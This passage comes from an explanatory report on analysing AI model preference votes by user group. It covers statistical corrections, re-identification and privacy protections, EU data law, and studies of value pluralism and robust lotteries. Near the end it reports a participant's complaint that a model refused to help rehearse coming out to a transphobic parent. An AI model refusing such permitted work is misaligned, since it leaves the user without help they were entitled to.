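The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the published findings. The analyst sorts the 616 p-values (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect) from smallest to largest and compares the kth value with k × 0.05 / 616. Every result up to the last one below its limit counts as a finding. If the last one is the 40th, its p-value is below 0.0032. Chance alone would produce about two p-values that small, or 5% of the 40.

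Even real effects that pass will often be overestimated. If the true effect is 20 points and only estimates above 53 points pass, every published estimate will be more than two and a half times the true effect.

These corrections also require the analyst to count every test, including those not reported. An analyst who tries HUMAINE's five questions with and without style control has run 6,160 tests, even if the article reports only one. Preregistration addresses this by having the analyst publish the groups, the models, the rules for excluding users and the planned tests before seeing the votes. This is easy on a live site, where an analyst can publish the code in January and run it on votes cast from February onwards.

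When the votes have already been collected, the analyst can randomly split the users into two halves, explore one half freely, and test only the most promising results on the other. If the first half produces 31 false positives, fewer than one should pass the 5% threshold in the same direction in the second. All of a user's votes must stay in the same half, or one person's habits could appear in both and make a false result look confirmed.

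Small groups may have too few votes to split in half. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* analysed a later copy of the HUMAINE data, limited to 15 models, in which the largest ethnic group had 14,266 votes and the smallest had 1,392. Half of the smallest group's votes would give about 93 per model, enough to confirm a difference of 10 percentage points but not one of 5. For such groups, it is better to wait for new votes, which also show whether the difference lasts.

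### What to report

A credible claim that a group prefers a particular model should come with:

- how the voters joined, and how many people declined to vote
- the source and date of each profile fact, with an error rate from a hand check
- the number of users as well as votes in each group, and the share of votes from the heaviest users
- the size of the effect in Elo points or win rate, with a margin of error that allows for repeated votes
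- the result before and after removing suspicious users, and before and after controlling for topic and style
- the number of groups, models and versions of the analysis that the analyst tried, and which of them the analyst chose in advance
- the result on votes that played no part in finding the effect

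## What are the privacy risks, and what reduces them?

The main risk is re-identification, which means working out who a person is from data that don't include their name. The profile of the 58-year-old Canadian nurse in the invented record at the start fits thousands of people, and almost anyone could have asked for help in refusing a brother a loan. But a colleague who has heard about the brother might recognise her from her profile and that request together. The colleague could then use her account number to find everything else she had asked, perhaps about her health or about finding a new job. Her votes may also reveal a political opinion that is not in her profile, for example through a choice between two answers about abortion.

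If one prompt identifies its writer, it can expose all of that person's other prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50 contains an identifying detail. Someone who writes a single prompt has a 2% chance of revealing who they are. The chance rises to 33% after 20 prompts and 87% after 100.

### Rare combinations

A profile can single someone out even when each fact in it is common. Of Scale AI's users in September 2025, 7.4% were 55 or over, 5.1% had at most a high school education and 2.1% lived in Oceania. If these traits were independent, the share of users with all three would be

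0.074 × 0.051 × 0.021 = 0.000079

or about one in 12,600. On a platform with 10,000 users, someone with this combination would have about a 45% chance of being the only one. The traits probably aren't independent. If older users left school earlier than younger ones, for example, the combination would be somewhat more common.

The public datasets contain groups almost this small. In HUMAINE, Black supporters of Reform UK supplied 26 comparisons across three age bands, so there were at most 26 of them. A relative who knew that one of them had taken part, and knew their age, might have only about nine conversations to read. PRISM averaged 20 participants per country of birth, and most countries had far fewer because Britain and the United States supplied large samples. Its profiles also include each person's own description of their values.

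The classic demonstration of this risk dates from the 1990s, when Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the list of voters in Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six voters on the list had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal area, so Sweeney could identify the governor's hospital records. She later estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code uniquely identified 87% of Americans, though Philippe Golle recalculated the figure as 63%.

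### What prompts give away

Age bands are much safer than dates of birth, but comparison data also contain free text, which Sweeney's hospital records did not. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for local landscapers and for people with her surname. Prompts are often longer than searches, and people paste in emails, contracts and résumés because the model can't give a useful answer without the details.

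Scale AI runs users' messages through software that removes or masks names, contact information and other sensitive details, but even very good software misses some. If 2% of the 583,043 prompts in its study of professions contained an identifying detail, and the software caught 95% of these, it would miss about 580. A message can also identify its writer without containing anything that looks like personal information, such as a name, address or telephone number. For example, everyone on an island would know who wrote "I'm the only midwife on the island."

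Language models can also infer facts that people never stated. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models with web access, GPT-4o and o3, only the usernames of 1,384 people on X, formerly Twitter. They asked the models to guess each person's age group, gender, social class and politics. The people had shared their usernames in a 2018 survey that recruited through Prolific, so the researchers could check the guesses against each person's own answers. GPT-4o was right more than half the time on all four traits, and o3 was right more than half the time on all but politics.

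That is weaker than it sounds, because one of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64 and "middle class" combined three of the survey's five answers. Someone who always guessed the largest category might have done about as well. Gender was the easiest attribute to guess. In a smaller test with invented accounts, the models also made guesses when X had suspended the account and they could see only a name and a picture, so some of their guesses probably rested on stereotypes. But both models are now old, and later ones may well do better.

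If models can infer profiles from text, a platform that never asks about politics may still hold data that reveal its users' politics. An outsider could also add estimated profiles to votes that a site published without profile data. People who shared their usernames in 2018 could not have known that, seven years later, a chatbot would be able to read their accounts and guess their social class. People whose prompts are in a public dataset today likewise cannot know what future models will be able to infer about them.

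### Broad categories and minimum group sizes

The simplest protection is to record less detail. A platform can replace "58" with "55 or over", "nurse" with "healthcare" and "Canada" with "North America". Scale's published tables use categories like these, but combining them still produces small groups. Six continents, five levels of education, five age groups and 12 professions make 1,800 combinations, so a platform with 10,000 users would have an average of fewer than six people in each.

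A platform can therefore also refuse to report on small groups. Scale AI promises to analyse only groups of at least 100 distinct users. Counting users instead of votes matters because one person could cast 100 votes. The table shows how many users a platform would need before it could expect 100 in each group, given Scale's shares and assuming that the traits are independent.

| Group | Share of users | Platform size needed |
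|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 7.4% | about 1,400 |
| Living in Oceania | 2.1% | about 4,800 |
| Aged 55 or over and living in Oceania | 0.16% | about 64,000 |
| Also with at most a high school education | 0.008% | about 1.3 million |

Two results that each meet the limit can still expose someone when compared. Suppose a site reports that 67 of its 112 midwives preferred model A to model B, and that 66 of its 111 midwives outside Oceania did. By subtraction, the one midwife in Oceania preferred A. To prevent this, the site has to check each new result against everything it has already published, which becomes harder as the number of filters on a ranking grows. A limit also doesn't hide a unanimous vote, because a report that all 100 members of a group chose A reveals how each of them voted.

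Minimum group sizes also make it harder to find people whom the overall ranking serves badly, which is one of the main reasons for collecting profiles. The 40 blind users in the earlier example, who strongly prefer a model that works well with a screen reader, would be left out if the minimum were 100. Merging them with other disabled users would make the group large enough but dilute that preference. It would be better to recruit 60 more blind users, if the platform can find them.

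### Separate storage and restricted access

A platform can store profiles and votes separately, replace account numbers with random codes, and let only a few employees hold the key that connects a code to an account. This practice, called pseudonymisation, limits what a thief or a curious analyst learns from either file alone.

Alizadeh and colleagues used a version of this approach. One of the researchers, who already held the survey data, ran the models and gave the rest of the team hashed usernames. A hash function turns a name into a string of characters that can't be directly converted back. However, someone with a list of likely usernames can hash each one and look for matches, unless the hash uses a secret key. This arrangement protected the participants only from the other researchers. OpenAI still received the usernames because its models had to look up the accounts.

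Deleting the codes would stop anyone from linking one person's prompts to each other. But an analyst needs to know which votes came from the same person to correct for repeated votes. One solution is to let the analyst run calculations on the data without receiving the records.

Chatterji and colleagues worked this way in their 2025 study of ChatGPT use. Software sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher had to read them. To study occupation and education, the team used a data clean room, a secure system that combines two datasets without showing analysts the individual records. The researchers submitted their calculations and got back totals for groups of at least 100 users. They could learn how much of programmers' use was for work, but not what any particular programmer had asked. An analyst could also fit a ranking and correct for repeated votes in a clean room.

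Users still have to trust whoever runs such a system, and a court can make a company keep data it planned to delete. During a lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*, OpenAI had to keep some user data from April to September 2025. It said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. A company can reduce this risk by deleting a user's exact date of birth after working out their age band, because it can't be made to preserve data it has already deleted.

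### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The platform adds random noise to the result so that, whatever votes one user cast,

P(result with this user's actual votes) ≤ e^ε × P(result with any other votes from this user)

where ε (the Greek letter epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. When ε is 1, no change in one person's votes can make any result more than 2.72 times as likely. If an outsider thought it equally likely that a user had voted for A or for B, the published result could raise their confidence in the right answer to 73% at most.

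For a count, such as the number of votes for A, a standard method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If m is the largest number of votes that one user may contribute, the noise has a standard deviation of

√2 × m / ε

When each user has one vote and ε is 1, the noise is about 1.4 votes. In a group with 50 votes, this shifts A's win rate by about 3 percentage points if the total number of votes is public. If each user may cast up to 20 votes, the noise has to hide all 20, so it grows to about 28 votes, or 57 percentage points. A true win rate of 60% could easily come out as 3% or 117%.

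The next table compares this noise with the sampling error when the two models are evenly matched and every vote is independent. All columns except the first are in percentage points.

| Votes in the group | Sampling error | Noise, one vote per user | Noise, up to 20 votes per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 57 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

In the running example of 200 younger and 200 older users, protecting both win rates would add only about 1 point of noise to the 15-point gap. If the platform allowed 20 votes per user but still collected only 200 votes from each group, the noise would be about 20 points, enough to hide the gap.

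A cap on the number of votes per user therefore matters as much as ε. A cap of 20 would remove very little of Scale's data, since few of its users vote more than 20 times. But a small group needs a much lower cap, and the platform would then have to drop the extra votes of its most active users.

Each additional result weakens the privacy protection. HUMAINE counts every vote in three groups, one each for age, ethnicity and politics. To keep the total ε at 1, an analyst could use an ε of one third for each characteristic, which triples the noise. Covering all five of HUMAINE's questions in the same way would multiply the noise by 15. A live ranking updated weekly would also need to divide its ε among the weeks.

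Differential privacy can be better for small groups than a strict minimum group size, though, if the platform publishes few results and counts one vote per user. For the 40 blind users, the noise at an ε of 1 would be about 3.5 points, less than half the sampling error. The platform could publish their result with a wide margin of error, whereas a minimum of 100 users would suppress it.

Adding noise protects counts and rankings, but not the prompts behind them. To learn why older people preferred a model, researchers have to look at their prompts and the answers they read, and enough noise to hide a person's writing would usually make the text useless for this. Public releases such as PRISM therefore have to rely on other protections.

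### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A platform needs a legal basis to use such information, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user can withdraw it. Arena relies mainly on legitimate interests when it uses demographic and profile data to analyse and improve its service.

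The GDPR also requires a company to state its purposes when it collects data, and bars it from reusing the data for an incompatible purpose. Scientific research generally counts as compatible if the researchers protect the people concerned, but selling the data is not treated the same way. Yupp presented its profile form as a way to personalise the service, so a European user could reasonably ask whether that purpose also covered selling feedback to AI companies.

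The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or, under certain conditions, research. Less strict rules apply to age, education and profession. The law therefore makes it harder to study differences between groups defined by the restricted traits, for which the evidence is already weakest, although a survey panel can ask its members for explicit consent before a study starts.

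These rules can apply to a platform even if its form doesn't ask about ethnicity or politics. Health was among the most common subjects in HUMAINE's conversations, and a question about one's own symptoms is health data. Arena asks users not to submit sensitive information, and its policy states that European users who do so anyway must consent to the use of that information. Typing a question about a rash probably doesn't amount to explicit consent.

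### When are votes still personal data?

A platform that sells its users' votes usually removes the names but keeps the key that connects each vote to an account. Whether the buyer then holds personal data depends on the circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

The case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the board had not told them about this, and the EU's data protection supervisor agreed. A lower court annulled the supervisor's decision. In September 2025 the higher court set aside that judgment and sent the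 case back.

Three parts of the ruling bear on preference data:

- Personal opinions are closely linked to the people who hold them, so they are information about those people. A vote for one answer over another, especially with a written reason, probably counts as an opinion in this sense.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. They may stop being personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people behind them.
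- The duty to inform people depends on what the organisation that collects the data can identify at the time of collection. It applies even if the eventual recipient can't identify anyone.

The ruling concerned the data rules for the EU's own institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical terms. A platform that knows its users' names would therefore have to tell them at sign-up who will receive their votes, however well it disguises the votes later. A buyer who receives only votes and age bands may be outside the GDPR, but that is much harder to argue if the buyer also receives the full text of the prompts, because the prompts may identify people.

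The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package that aims to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The proposal would change the definition of personal data so that the same information could be personal for one organisation and not for another. The member states agreed on the Council's position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council will negotiate with the European Parliament from this position, and the existing rules apply until a new law takes effect.

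The member states' version keeps the definition, but the privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that it creates "massive loopholes for AI" elsewhere in the GDPR. The standards for pseudonymisation may matter most for preference data, since they could determine how thoroughly a platform must disguise votes before sharing them.

### What platforms promise

Arena and Scale make very different promises about user data. Arena's September 2025 policy lets it share prompts, votes and other personal information with model developers, who may use them to improve their products. Arena may also publish data from the site, including personal information, and it warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want made public. It promises not to try to re-identify data after removing identifying details, but that promise doesn't bind anyone who downloads a public release. Users can ask Arena to delete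 their data, but it may be unable to verify the identity of someone without an account, and it can't recall copies others have made.

Scale AI shares less of its data. Besides masking personal details and setting a minimum group size, it promises that no researcher will read users' raw messages and that no outside party will get the votes behind the ranking. It may still give outsiders very similar data once that data is at least 60 days old. Scale says it restricts access to stop developers from tuning their models to the ranking, but the restrictions also protect users. However, they prevent outsiders from checking Scale's findings about professions. Scale also knows more about its users, because it verifies their identities and holds their résumés.

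Researchers see Prolific's panel members as ID numbers, not names. But researchers can ask for more, as the 2018 survey did when it requested Twitter usernames, and an ID number does little to protect someone who describes their own life in a conversation. The whole HUMAINE dataset is public, so its participants' privacy depends on what Prolific removed before publication. Restricting access later would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

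One compromise would be to publish the votes with broad profiles but without the prompts, and let researchers apply to study the text in a clean room. Researchers could refit the rankings and correct for repeated votes with the published data alone, but they would need the text to separate differences in groups' tastes from differences in the questions they ask.

A company's privacy promises may also fail to protect users if it is sold or shuts down. Arena's policy allows it to transfer personal information to a buyer if the company is sold or becomes insolvent. Telecom Live reported that Yupp let users download their data before it closed, but downloading data does not delete the company's copy. It is not publicly known whether Yupp later deleted that copy. Its blockchain could make deletion harder if it held anything that linked a vote to an account. Deleting Yupp's own records would also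 not delete the feedback it had already sold.

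## Does one notion of a good answer fit all users?

Nearly everyone can probably share one standard of accuracy, but people differ in the tone they like and in the values they want an answer to express. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- One model can rank first in most groups.
- One kind of answer can suit most people.
- One standard should govern how everyone evaluates answers.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If model A beats model B 55% of the time among nurses, lawyers and everyone else, A ranks first in every group, but users in each group still prefer B's answer 45% of the time. The kind of answer most users prefer can also be a poor standard for evaluation. Scale AI's voters favoured longer answers, but evaluators shouldn't reward length for that reason.

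People who want different answers can still share a standard. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Both groups would presumably object if the reply gave the wrong helpline number.

### What 15,000 people chose

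Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether people's preferences vary more than models' answers do. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or for advice on talking to one's mother. For each prompt, they picked the best of four short answers.

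One of the four was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers chose the other three to express different values. For 70% of the prompts, these answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in a worldwide survey:

- traditional values (religion, family and authority) versus secular-rational ones (reason and individual choice)
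- survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression (diversity, the environment and a say in decisions)

Each set had an answer at either end of the dimension, scored 0 and 1, and a balanced answer, scored 0.5. A person's score was the average score of the answers they chose. In every country, the scores centred on the balanced position but spread widely in all directions.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, almost all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

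The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models. Participants saw roughly seven prompts on each dimension, and the main analysis dropped every prompt where they chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, which leaves about three choices per dimension. If everyone had identical tastes and was equally likely to pick each of the other three answers, 37% of people would still score above 0.5 and 37% below it by chance after three choices. The models' scores covered every prompt, so chance affected them much less. An analyst could check for stable differences by testing whether people who chose traditional answers on half of their prompts also did so on the other half.

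The default answer's popularity is also evidence that one kind of answer can suit many people. People picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two answers and the other side one. When they included these choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although many people in every country still scored on the survival side. The 41% figure would therefore probably have been higher if they had been included.

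Preferences varied much more within countries than between them. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well on questions about God, abortion or national pride, but not on these everyday prompts. Knowing a user's country would therefore have helped little in predicting which answer they preferred.

### Candidate answers that are too alike

People can express a preference only between the answers they see. Researchers usually collect preference data by having one or more models write each candidate answer independently. If these answers tend to be of the same kind, the data can't show that some people wanted another kind.

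When a model wrote four answers to one of the survey's prompts independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average across models. If every answer has the same chance p of being traditional, then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

and p is about 4%. In a comparison of two such answers, exactly one of them is traditional about 8% of the time (2 × 0.04 × 0.96). Someone who always preferred traditional answers could show it in only about 8 comparisons out of 100. The rest would record what they thought of the answers' length, tone or accuracy.

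This preference might not affect a ranking. If models A and B each give traditional answers 4% of the time, voters who like those answers give neither model an advantage. Two groups on a comparison site may therefore rank the models in the same order because they want the same things, or because the models are too similar for the groups' different preferences to affect the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a single model to write at once four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets of four with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

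They also tested whether a model could learn more from the varied answers. GPT-4o played a user who always prefers one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one, and chose among candidate answers to prompts from PRISM. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether their new answers were more traditional than the original model's. A result of 50% means that training made no difference. With one common training method, a small Llama model scored as follows:

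| Candidate answers | Judged more traditional than the original model's |
|---|---|
| Written independently by one model | 49% |
| PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | 56% |
| Written together by one model told to vary them | 81% |

Variety among the answers therefore mattered more than the number of models. But a simulated user who always applies the same rule is much easier to learn from than a real person, and the same judge both made the choices and graded the results. Varied answers are also less useful for ranking models because they are no longer what a model would normally write. Votes on them are better evidence of what people want than of which existing model people should use.

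Zhang and colleagues then used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. The annotators came from the same five countries as the 15,000 survey participants but were not the same people. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so differences in what people ask can't confound comparisons between groups on these prompts. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and most voting sites don't record such explanations.

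The paper's main text does not report which answers these annotators preferred or how groups differed, so the comparisons are so far mainly a resource for answering the question. Only a subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, because the recruitment company did not deliver the mix of people that the researchers had asked for. All the annotators also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English.

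### What people ask for in their own words

Asking people directly avoids the problem of limited choices. PRISM's 1,500 participants each wrote a few sentences describing how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these descriptions by the values people asked for or rejected. The table shows the most common requests, followed by the main points of dispute.

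| Value | Asked for it | Asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 0% |
| Kindness and support | 23% | under 1% |
| Usefulness | 22% | 0% |
| Politeness | 22% | under 1% |
| Protection from harm | 21% | 0% |
| Sounding human | 9% | 5% |
| Guardrails, such as content rules | 7% | 3% |
| Taking sides or influencing users | 1% | 18% |

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things, because fewer than a quarter asked for each value other than truthfulness. But people who didn't mention a value did not necessarily reject it. The descriptions averaged 40 words, and people wrote whatever came to mind. Someone who asked only for accuracy probably still did not want to be insulted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge this limit and add that people may not mention qualities that models already have.

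Disagreement is clearer over whether a model should seem human. Some participants wanted a model that felt like a real person, and a few said that even false compassion would help. Others found a human-sounding model creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. No single tone can satisfy both groups, though 85% of participants mentioned neither view.

Even truthfulness meant different things to different people. Some wanted the consensus of experts or reliable sources, some wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and others wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. These requests can conflict when most experts reject a view. But most people who asked for truthfulness just used words like "factual" or "accurate". The study doesn't count how many people wanted each kind of truthfulness, so it can't show how common such conflicts are.

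Many requests were also conditional. One participant wanted a model that never sounded human unless asked to, and others wanted different behaviour for professional work and for storytelling. Participants can't express such a rule by voting between two answers.

The study also found that men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for kindness and support. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 9 points less likely to ask for kindness. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness.

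Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale are right to call these results exploratory. They tested 13 values against many characteristics. They also used the same data to choose which categories to compare and to test the differences, which makes chance differences look more convincing. One researcher coded all the descriptions and a second coded a tenth of them. Their agreement score was 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even if the differences are real, they concern what people thought to mention. For example, Latin Americans mentioned truthfulness less often, but nobody in the study asked for a less truthful model.

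### What pooling does to disagreement

A pooled ranking can hide a preference reversal, as in the example of the lawyers and nurses. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* examines Arena votes on 23 models for reversals between prompt languages, and reports reversal rates of 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs of models.

These figures don't mean that 42% to 47% of people disagreed with the ranking. They match the chance that two votes, drawn at random from those on a given pair, come from languages whose majorities prefer different models:

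reversal rate = 2 × s × (1 − s)

where s is the share of votes from languages whose majority prefers the first model. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts favoured Gemini and English prompts favoured Claude. The first three languages supplied 32 of the 86 votes, so s is 0.37 and the rate is 47%. The rate would be the same whether the majorities were 51% or 100%, and it can never exceed 50%.

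The majorities are uncertain because only five of the votes on this pair came with Chinese prompts, ten with Russian ones and 17 with Polish ones. If people had no preference between two models, each language's majority would be random, and the English majority would differ from all three others one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so if every pair were evenly matched, this would happen in about 32 of them by chance. Many pairs are not evenly matched, so the true number would be lower, but finding a handful of pairs where English differs from the rest is weak evidence that speakers of different languages want different models.

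Training on pooled votes can hide differences in a similar way. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, and measured how strongly each model favoured the answers that people with different levels of education had chosen. The models tended to fit the choices of small education groups less closely. An average that counts every comparison equally mostly hides this, because small groups supply few comparisons. But each test used only 425 comparisons, so the results for the smallest groups must be very noisy. The results also measure how well the models learned each group's choices, not what the group wanted.

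Imai and colleagues propose a training method that lets the strength of preferences vary. It predicts that someone will choose the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in quality))

where quality is what the model has learned to value and β measures how strongly people respond to it. Ordinary training uses one β for everyone, while the new method draws β from a distribution. On PRISM, this improved the average fit across groups without using profiles. But β is always positive, so the method can represent people who care more or less about the same quality, but not people who want opposite things.

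### A set of winners

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposes replacing the single winner with a set of models. It builds on an older voting method called a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability of selection. The method sets the probabilities so that a model drawn at random wins at least half the time against any single rival. If one model beats every other head to head, it gets a probability of 100%.

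The method is most useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose that among Spanish speakers, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3 and model 3 beats model 1, each 80% of the time. A Bradley–Terry ranking would give all three the same score, as if people had no preference between them. The maximal lottery gives each model a probability of one third, because any single model would lose to one of the others 80% of the time.

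A maximal lottery can change sharply when the mix of voters changes slightly. Suppose English speakers agree with Spanish speakers about the other two pairs but prefer model 1 to model 3 by 80% to 20%. If English speakers have 51% of the weight, model 1 beats both rivals and gets 100% of the lottery. If they have 49%, the preferences form a circle again, and models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each.

A robust lottery guards against this by choosing the probabilities that do best under the least favourable mix of groups. In the running example, 60% of younger users and 45% of older users prefer A to B. If the groups are the same size, A wins 52.5% of the pooled votes, so the maximal lottery always selects A, even though A wins only 45% of older users' votes.

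The robust lottery selects A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Counting a model's contest with itself as a tie, its weakest results are

against B, among older users: ⅔ × 45% + ⅓ × 50% = 46.7%

against A, among younger users: ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 40% = 46.7%

No other mix of the two models guarantees more. The improvement on 45% is real but small.

On Arena's 2025 votes, the maximal lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery, which protects all four language groups, spread its choice across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The paper proves that if one model beats every other model in every group, the robust lottery selects only that model.

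The paper also tested robust lotteries on 15 models and four ethnic groups from HUMAINE, using votes held back from the calculation. More protection raised the win rate in the lowest-scoring groups and lowered it modestly in the highest-scoring ones. The paper shows these changes in charts but doesn't state their size.

This is weak evidence that ethnic groups need different models. The held-back votes included only about 280 from the smallest group, or fewer than three for each pair of models. Spreading the choice over several models also protects against mistakes about which one is best. On Arena, the lottery's win rate on new votes differed from its win rate on the votes used to calculate the lottery. Full protection cut this gap from about 6 percentage points to 2. The same benefit could explain some of the improvement in HUMAINE even if ethnicity made no difference. Shuffling people's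 ethnicities, as suggested earlier for ages, would show how much.

### Four ways to respond

A platform that finds disagreement can publish one ranking with stated weights, rank the models separately for each group, protect the worst-served group, or tailor its choice to each person. The next table applies these options to the running example, assuming that the groups are the same size and that each vote reflects a lasting preference.

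| Policy | Younger users who get the answer they prefer | Older users who get the answer they prefer | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, so everyone gets A | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Robust lottery | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Each group gets its own favourite | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Each person gets their own favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One ranking is enough for a school or hospital that has to buy a single model, but the publisher should state which population the weights represent and what mix of users would change the ranking. In this example, a buyer would then know to choose B if fewer than a third of its users were young.

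Ranking models by group helps only when groups have different favourites and each group has cast enough votes to show the difference. Even in this example, where the favourites differ, 45% of older users would be better off with the model recommended to younger users.

Protecting the worst-served group suits a public service that people can't easily leave. Here it helps older users by 3 points and hurts younger users by 7, so someone has to decide whether that is fair. It is also easy to protect the wrong group, because a small group can appear worst served by chance. Partial pooling before choosing the lottery would reduce this risk. A harder problem arises if every model serves blind users equally badly. Each model will then win half its comparisons among them, so the comparisons won't reveal the problem. To detect it, a platform would have to ask people whether the answers met their needs.

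Tailoring answers to individuals offers by far the largest potential gain, because most disagreement is within groups. However, the 100% figure is a ceiling that no current method comes near. In PRISM-X, personal codes learned from people's past ratings added little beyond training on everyone's ratings. People also differ over whether they want tailoring. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, 12% of participants asked for some form of customisation and 1% asked for no customisation.

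If users can choose the kind of answer they get, a site doesn't need to predict what they want. It could offer two or three models from a robust lottery's set, or a setting for shorter or warmer answers. This requires no profile, and users can switch to suit the task, such as a formal tone at work and a playful one for a bedtime story. But switching takes effort, and many people never change a default, so the choice of default would still matter.

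### Do group rankings invite stereotyping?

A list headed "best models for women" suggests that women all want the same thing, and that a woman who prefers another model is unusual. The harm grows if a platform applies the ranking automatically. It might give older users simpler answers because older users on average chose them, and a retired physicist would get a worse answer without knowing why. Older users would then have fewer chances to vote for more complex answers, so the platform's data could seem to confirm that they prefer simpler ones.

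Defenders of group rankings can reply that a ranking based on a group's real votes is better than the guess the group would otherwise get. Language models told to answer as members of a group often exaggerate or misstate its views. An overall ranking isn't neutral either, since it mostly reflects the preferences of the largest groups. Without results by group, nobody could show that a model works badly for people who use screen readers.

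These replies justify measuring group differences more than using them to decide what each person sees. A platform can study whether older people are served badly without adjusting its answers to a user's age. If it publishes group rankings, it can make the overlap between groups clear by showing how many people in each group preferred the other model. If it knows the reason for a preference, it can also label the ranking by that reason. A label such as "best for short answers" helps people of any age who want short answers, without implying anything about those who don't.

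### A common standard for accuracy and safety

The case for a common standard is strongest for accuracy. A wrong drug dose harms patients regardless of the tone they prefer, and people who vote for an answer containing one have usually missed the error. If one group votes for wrong answers more often than another, that is a reason to help its members spot errors, not to give them a separate ranking that rewards wrong answers.

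User votes alone can't ensure accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny and the models date from 2023, but the problem remains because people often ask about things they don't already know.

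Safety needs a common standard for a different reason. An answer that helps someone defraud or injure another person may please the user who asked for it, but the victim does not get to rate it. Measuring the user's preference more accurately, or ranking the models separately for similar users, would not help the victim.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as unsafe. Of the 162 PRISM participants who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed views. Some critics called guardrails censorship, but others had practical complaints. One participant was frustrated when a model refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Several wanted models to replace refusals with warnings that users could override. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale regard this division as moral, so more data about preferences would not resolve it. They agree with the philosopher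 Iason Gabriel that the process for choosing a model's principles should be fair and democratic.

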